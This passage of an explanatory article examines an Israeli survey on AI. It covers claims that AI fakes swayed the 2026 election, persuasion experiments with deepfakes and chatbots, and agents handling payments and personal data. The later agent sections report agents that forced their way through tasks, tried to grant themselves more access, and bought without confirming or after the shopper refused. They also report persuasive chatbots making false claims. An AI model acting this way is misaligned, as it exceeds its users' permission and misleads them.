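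Shahar's friends are not a representative sample, but her result suggests that personalised advice may change fewer votes than feared. A chatbot that infers a user's opinions from old conversations will tend to recommend a party the user already likes. Undecided voters are at greater risk because they may mistake a guess for an objective assessment. Shahar cites research by Jennifer Logg, a psychologist at Georgetown University, who found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

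### Why people misjudge what influenced them

People are poor at identifying the causes of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

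A vote can have many causes. Someone who left Likud in October 2026 may have seen an AI-made video of Netanyahu, but also lived through four years of government, a war and family arguments. The video is easy to remember and makes a good story, particularly after the news that it was fake, but the person might still have left Likud without it.

The word "changed" is also vague. Suppose Noa is undecided between Yashar and Together, sees an unflattering video of Bennett and votes for Yashar. She may say the video changed her vote, even if she had been leaning towards Yashar for weeks. Others who reported a change may have wavered for a few days and then voted as they had always intended.

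Careless answers cause a different problem, and they distort small percentages most. If a share r of respondents tick yes or no at random, and t is the true share of yes answers among the rest, the survey will find:

observed share = r/2 + (1 − r) × t

If 10% of respondents answered at random, half of them saying yes, they would account for five points of the 13% who reported a changed vote. The true share among the other respondents would then be (13 − 5)/0.9, or 8.9%, which is nearly a third lower. The same correction would reduce the 41% who changed a position only to 40%.

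The Pew Research Center reported in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) that 12% of American adults under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is practically zero. The survey was of people who had signed up to answer questions online. If Bezeq used a similar panel, a good part of its 13% could also be false answers.

Some errors push the result down. The question covers only people who later learned that the content was AI-made, so it leaves out anyone still fooled. Some people are also too embarrassed to admit that a fake changed their vote, or believe that only others fall for fakes. These omissions could be large. A true figure above 13% is possible but seems unlikely, because experiments have found only far smaller effects.

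### From changed votes to seats

If 13% of voters changed their vote, they account for 15.6 of the Knesset's 120 seats, but their effect on the result depends on the net vote shift, which is the number of votes a party or bloc gains from these changes minus the number it loses. Press coverage that treats the 13% as interference in the election leaves out this calculation.

Take two blocs, and suppose that 55% of the changes favour the first and 45% the second. The first bloc gains 7.15% of all votes (0.55 × 13%) and loses 5.85% (0.45 × 13%). Its net gain is 1.3% of the votes, or about 1.6 seats. In general:

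net vote shift = c × (2s − 1)

Here c is the share of voters who changed and s is the share of the changes that favoured the bloc.

| Split of the changes | Net vote shift | Seats gained by the favoured bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 |
| 55–45 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| 60–40 | 2.6% | 3.1 |
| 76–24 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| 100–0 | 13% | 15.6 |

The other bloc loses as many seats as the favoured one gains, so a 55–45 split changes the gap between them by about three seats.

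In the actual election, Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, Eisenkot's 48 and the Arab parties 19, according to ynet. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* notes that neither bloc reached the 61 seats needed for a majority without the Arab parties. AI-made content would have had to take eight seats from Netanyahu's bloc to deprive it of a majority, which would require the changed votes to split about 76 to 24 against it. A 58 to 42 split in its favour would have been enough to produce its five-seat lead over Eisenkot's bloc.

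Vote changes within a bloc reduce the effect further. If half of the 13% moved between parties of the same bloc, for instance from Together to Yashar, only 6.5% crossed between blocs, and a 55–45 split among them amounts to 0.8 seats.

Seats in the Knesset are roughly proportional to votes, but a party must reach the electoral threshold of 3.25% to win any, so a tiny shift can decide whether it gets about four seats or none. In 2026 the smallest party to win seats had 5.1%, so a loss of 1.3% would not have pushed it out. In 2022 the left-wing party Meretz got 3.16% and missed the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If Bezeq's respondents had the 2022 election in mind, even a very small net shift could have mattered.

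### Experiments with deepfakes

Deepfakes are AI-made videos or recordings in which real people appear to say or do things they never did. Researchers can measure their effect directly in experiments by randomly choosing who sees a deepfake and then comparing the groups.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed fabricated scandals about a politician to 5,750 Americans. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but about as many believed the same story as audio or text. Fakes can therefore fool many people, as Bezeq's 41% suggests, but AI seems to make a lie little more convincing, and its main effect may be to make fakes cheaper to produce.

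Believing a fake does not necessarily change how someone votes. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic leader appeared to make an offensive joke about Christ. Opinions of the politician fell, but opinions of his party did not change significantly. The party result is more relevant to Israel, where people vote for a party's list of candidates. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on opinions of the party.

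Research on political advertisements, which is far more extensive, gives a rough idea of how much AI-made content might change votes. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments, with about 34,000 people in total, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). Seeing an advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A shocking fake may well have more effect than an ordinary advertisement, and people can see dozens of fakes in a campaign.

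Even so, Bezeq's 13% is hard to account for. In the Internet Association's survey, 74% had seen AI used to defame someone, including those who saw it only rarely. If half of them believed at least one such fake, as in the experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, then 37% of Israelis would have been fooled. More than a third of that group would have had to switch parties to produce Bezeq's figure. This calculation is crude, because it leaves out AI-made content that defamed nobody and people who didn't notice that what they saw was made with AI, but the required rate of switching is very high.

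Learning that a video is fake may not undo its effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. This makes it more plausible that a fake could influence a voter who knows it is fake. But the participants had no loyalty to the person they were judging, whereas most voters already have firm opinions of the main candidates when a campaign begins.

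### Experiments with chatbots

Conversations with AI have produced larger effects than advertisements or deepfakes. The best evidence on elections comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), in which Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured support before and after.

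About 2,300 Americans took part in the US experiment, roughly two months before the 2024 presidential election. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters less. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the models moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. The models persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were inaccurate. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

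A move of 3.9 points on such a scale is likely to change votes only among people near the middle. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump, so a 3.9-point move is not the same as 3.9% of votes.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes chatbots persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less. The most persuasive setup moved people who had disagreed with a position about 26 points towards it. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

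These results concern opinions on issues, which are easier to change than party loyalties. The researchers in both studies also told the models to persuade the participants, who had agreed to take part in a political conversation. By contrast, when an Israeli asks Gemini to compare parties, nobody has instructed it to win votes for one side.

A rough upper estimate for Israel assumes that every chatbot favours the same bloc and that each conversation moves users' votes by 10 points towards it. If 3% of voters asked a chatbot for a recommendation, as in the American poll, the net vote shift would be 0.3%, or less than half a seat. If all of the 25% who were considering it had asked, the shift would be 2.5%, or three seats. Chatbots may all favour the same bloc for a particular voter profile, as in ynet's test, but are very unlikely to do so for all voters.

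The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about chatbots than about fakes, at least if a company or government trained a popular chatbot to favour a party.

### What would show a real effect

Researchers could follow the same voters through a campaign, recording which party each person preferred in August, which posts appeared on their phone, and how they said they had voted in October. If people who saw a particular fake moved away from the politician it targeted more than similar people who did not see it, that would be much better evidence of its effect than people's memories of changing their vote. It wouldn't be conclusive, since people who follow certain accounts may already be turning against the politician.

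Random assignment would solve this problem. Researchers can't ethically spread fakes before an election, but they can promptly send a random half of the participants a correction of each fake that goes viral. If the corrected group then votes differently, the fakes probably had an effect, provided the corrections don't change votes in some other way. The study would need to be large, because with 4,280 people in two equal groups, and 13% of each switching parties, the margin of error for the difference is ±2.0 points. Reducing it to 0.7 points, the average effect of an advertisement, would take about 18,000 people per group.

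Because the Sakhnin picture went online at a known time on election day, researchers could test its effect on turnout by checking whether voting in right-wing areas rose afterwards by more than is usual for those hours. Netanyahu made other appeals that day, so it would be hard to tell how much of any increase the picture caused.

Bezeq could improve its survey at little cost by asking people who changed their vote which party they left and which they chose. That would show whether the changes favoured one bloc. It could also ask some respondents about a video that never existed. If 9% said that video had changed their vote, false reports would explain all but about four of the 13 points.

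## Giving AI agents money, calendars and personal data

An AI agent may place a wrong order before its user notices, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. מנדזיצקי reports that 15% of respondents in Bezeq's survey said they already use agents, and a third expect to in future. Most of the survey's other results on agents are percentages of those current users, about 642 people.

| Result | Share of agent users | People in the sample | Share of all respondents |
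|---|---|---|---|
| Have let an agent transfer money or pay | 15% | 96 | 2.3% |
| Have used an agent to track income and spending | 29% | 186 | 4.4% |
| Would let an agent run their calendar | 27% | 173 | 4.1% |
| Have been surprised by something an agent did | 52% | 334 | 7.8% |
| Fear an agent will act against their wishes | 62% | 398 | 9.3% |

Bezeq has not published its definition of an agent. The 29% could include someone who uploaded a bank statement to ChatGPT and asked where the money went, even though the tool took no action on their behalf.

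Only 642 people answered, so the margin of error for the 15% who let an agent pay is ±2.8 points, compared with ±1.1 if the whole sample had answered. Even if the sample was random, the true share among agent users could be from about 12% to 18%.

商傳媒 reports the figure as a share of all AI users, which can't be right. That would mean 616 people in the sample had let an agent make payments, or 96% of everyone who uses an agent.

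The same article reports that 14% have let an agent manage their calendar and make decisions about it. If this is also a share of agent users, about half of those who would allow it have already done so. Letting an agent run a calendar is no more common than letting it pay, even though a wrongly moved meeting usually does less harm than a wrong payment. This may be because someone who has let an agent pay just once counts toward the 15%, while running a calendar is an ongoing arrangement.

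### Why more people have linked a card

Bezeq also found that 6% of AI users have connected a means of payment directly to an AI tool. That sounds like less than 15%, but it is a share of a much larger group. It amounts to about 247 people, two and a half times the 96 who have let an agent pay. (NEWSru.co.il gives the 6% as a share of Israelis, which adds only ten people.)

At least 151 people have therefore linked a card without letting an agent spend from it. Some may let the tool fill a shopping basket and then complete the purchase themselves. Others may have meant the card they use to pay for an AI subscription, which about 7% of Israelis pay for themselves. If so, the 6% may include few people who want an agent to shop for them.

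Some of the 96 may not be among the 247, because an agent that controls a web browser can pay with a card the shop already has on file, without the user having to link one to the AI tool.

Bezeq expects the 6% to jump next year, according to חתן. If the third of Israelis who expect to use agents all joined the 15% who already do, 48% would use them. If the new users let agents pay at the same rate as today's users, about 7% of Israelis (0.48 × 0.15) would have let an agent pay, three times the present share. The real figure will probably be lower, because late adopters of a technology tend to be more cautious with it.

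Surveys elsewhere also show a large gap between people's comfort with AI agents and their use of them. ynetnews' *Most online shoppers now use AI, raising new fraud risks for retailers* describes a survey in which 70% were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent making purchases for them, but only 13% had completed a purchase that an AI assistant referred them to. The survey comes from Riskified, which sells fraud protection to online shops and gains if retailers worry about agents.

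People seem to be much less willing to use an agent that can buy without their approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when a shopping agent may buy without asking, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. Riskified's 70% probably includes many people who assumed they would confirm the order. Bezeq's 15% may include such people too, because a user who approves each payment can still say they "let" the agent pay.

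### What a surprise can mean

The most alarming result about agents, that 52% of their users have been surprised by them, is also the vaguest. מנדזיצקי describes an action that surprised the user. 商傳媒 describes actions that went beyond what the user intended, and gives the 52% as a share of adult agent users. Its headline says more than half of agents act without permission, which misstates a share of users as a share of agents.

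A surprise from an AI assistant can be welcome. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tests assistants on errands for a simulated man called Evan. In one, Evan asks for a set of candles costing $62 and sets a limit of $70. The shop's basket page shows a code for 15% off, which Evan doesn't know about. An assistant that uses the code saves him $9.30, which may well surprise him. If the assistant overlooks the code, Evan pays full price and will probably never find out about the discount. A survey question about surprises would therefore pick up the saving but not the missed discount.

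Other surprises are harmful. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and checks for side effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made real progress on the tasks, but when they got stuck, they tended to force their way through instead of asking the user. Some agents tried to give themselves more access rights, and one used up all the storage space, which could have crashed the system. Both models are older than the best ones available in November 2026.

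An agent can also fail at a task it has done before. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports this from tests in which agents repeated identical tasks. It attributes the inconsistency partly to chance in how the agent carries out the task and partly to vague instructions, and recommends letting agents ask when a request is unclear. For example, an agent told to "order the usual" may buy the right coffee for three weeks and then a different brand.

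The 52% also depends on how much people use their agents, because Bezeq apparently asked whether a surprise had *ever* happened. If each task has the same chance p of a surprise, then over N tasks:

share surprised at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a result of 52%, p, the chance that an agent surprises its user on a given task, is about 7% if the typical user has given an agent 10 tasks, 1.5% after 50 tasks and 0.4% after 200. These figures are rough because users differ in how much they use agents and for what. An agent that surprises its user once in 250 tasks is a very different product from one that does so once in 14, but the survey result is consistent with both.

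The survey also can't show how many surprises cost money, because Bezeq didn't ask the 96 people who let an agent pay whether they had lost any. Even if it had, the margin of error could have been as large as ±10 points.

### How well agents handle money

Tests of agents that shop or pay show very large differences between models. *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026) has the best evidence on the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of its 80 payment tasks, and none made a payment or budget error.

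Zero errors in 80 tasks is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that errors never happen. An agent that made a payment error in 3.7% of such tasks would still complete 80 without an error about 5% of the time. Real shops also present situations that no test includes.

The models differed much more when sellers were dishonest. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed to trick the agent, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times. More than half of Israelis don't know how AI tools differ, and these differences appeared even between similarly named models from the same company.

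Most of these losses look preventable. Of the 141 scam events in the test, 112 (79%) were repeat charges or prices above the listed price. An agent can catch repeat charges by checking its receipts, and inflated prices by comparing the quote with the price list. An ordinary program could do both checks before any money leaves the account.

An agent can also waste a user's money by paying the right price for a useless report, and a bank would see nothing wrong with the transaction. The benchmark includes research questions for which agents bought data, and it counts spending as waste to the extent that the answer fell short. With equal spending on the two kinds of task, Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest waste, at $21.00 per $100, and $19.60 of that came from incomplete research answers.

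Older and smaller models do worse at ordinary shopping. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave eight freely downloadable models 100 shopping trials each, and the models reached the goal in 33% to 66% of trials. The most successful model also tended to put too much in the basket, while the least successful did too little. This suggests that over-buying is hard to remove because pushing a model to act more can increase both completed errands and unwanted items.

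*ShopSimulator* (January 2026) examined errors in failed shopping tasks by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In nearly 80% of the errors at the moment of purchase, the agent bought without confirming the details or even though the simulated shopper had said no. Because this is a share of errors, not of purchases, it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. But the errors give a concrete reason for concern to the 62% of agent users who fear that an agent will act against their wishes.

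The finding that 62% have this fear is compatible with 15% having let an agent pay, because the 15% could all be among the 38% who don't have it. Those who do have the fear may limit what the agent can access.

### Who bears the loss

When a purchase goes wrong, the user has usually paid already and has to get the money back. ynetnews points out that shopping with AI makes it less clear who is accountable. Many respondents find it easy to shift some of the blame for a mistake to AI, but that doesn't settle who should pay for it. If a shop charges twice for the same item, the shop owes a refund, whoever placed the order. It is harder to say who should pay if the agent misread a clear instruction, and a vague instruction makes the user partly responsible.

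Israel's Payment Services Law of 2019, which predates consumer AI agents, limits what customers lose when somebody misuses their card. But an agent normally has its user's permission to use the card, so a mistaken order probably would not count as misuse.

Consumer law is probably more useful. Israelis can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, for a fee of at most 5% of the price or 100 shekels, whichever is lower. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong 400-shekel headphones would lose up to 20 shekels and perhaps the cost of sending them back. They would have no similar right to cancel a bank transfer to the wrong person.

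According to *Preference Is Not Permission*, whether an agent may buy something without asking should depend partly on whether the purchase can be reversed, how the price compares with what the user normally spends, and whether any claim of urgency is credible. Bezeq's question covers both transferring money and making payments, which carry very different risks by that standard. Most of the 96 people may have let an agent order groceries, or some may have let it move their savings.

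### Personal data

An agent needs information about its user to do much of this. A shopping agent needs an address, and one that runs a calendar has access to medical appointments and the names of everyone its user meets. Half of the respondents said they would give an AI tool personal information in return for accurate answers, up from 35% in 2025. Sampling error can't explain the 15-point rise, but a change in the question could.

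More worryingly, 41% in the 2026 survey are willing to hand over personal documents and a sample of their voice. If they all belong to the half who would give personal information, they make up about four in five of that half. A short recording can be enough to make a convincing imitation of someone's voice, which they can't replace the way they can a leaked credit card.

商傳媒 reports that 56% have shared health data with AI, 38% private emotional matters, 37% financial details and 23% their political views. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all AI users or only of the half who are willing to share. If they are shares of that half, only about 28% of Israelis have shared health data. That seems too low, because 42% of adults say they acted on AI advice in a health decision, and few of them could have got useful advice without mentioning their health.

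If 56% of all AI users have shared health data, however, more people have given personal information than say they are willing to. This could happen because someone who types "I'm 52 and my knee hurts when I climb stairs" reveals their age and a medical complaint, but may think of it as asking a question.

מנדזיצקי reports that 54% delete the history of prompts they have typed, and describes this as self-protection. Deleting a conversation hides it from anyone who picks up the phone, but it may not immediately remove the company's copy, and it can't take back an address or card number that an agent has already given to a shop.

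Many people may be deleting their AI chat history to hide it from their families rather than from companies such as OpenAI. According to NEWSru.co.il, 28% check what their partner asks AI, and the share rises to 46% among those aged 18 to 34. Both figures probably cover only people who have a partner, since many in the younger group are single. Among parents, 54% check what their children ask.
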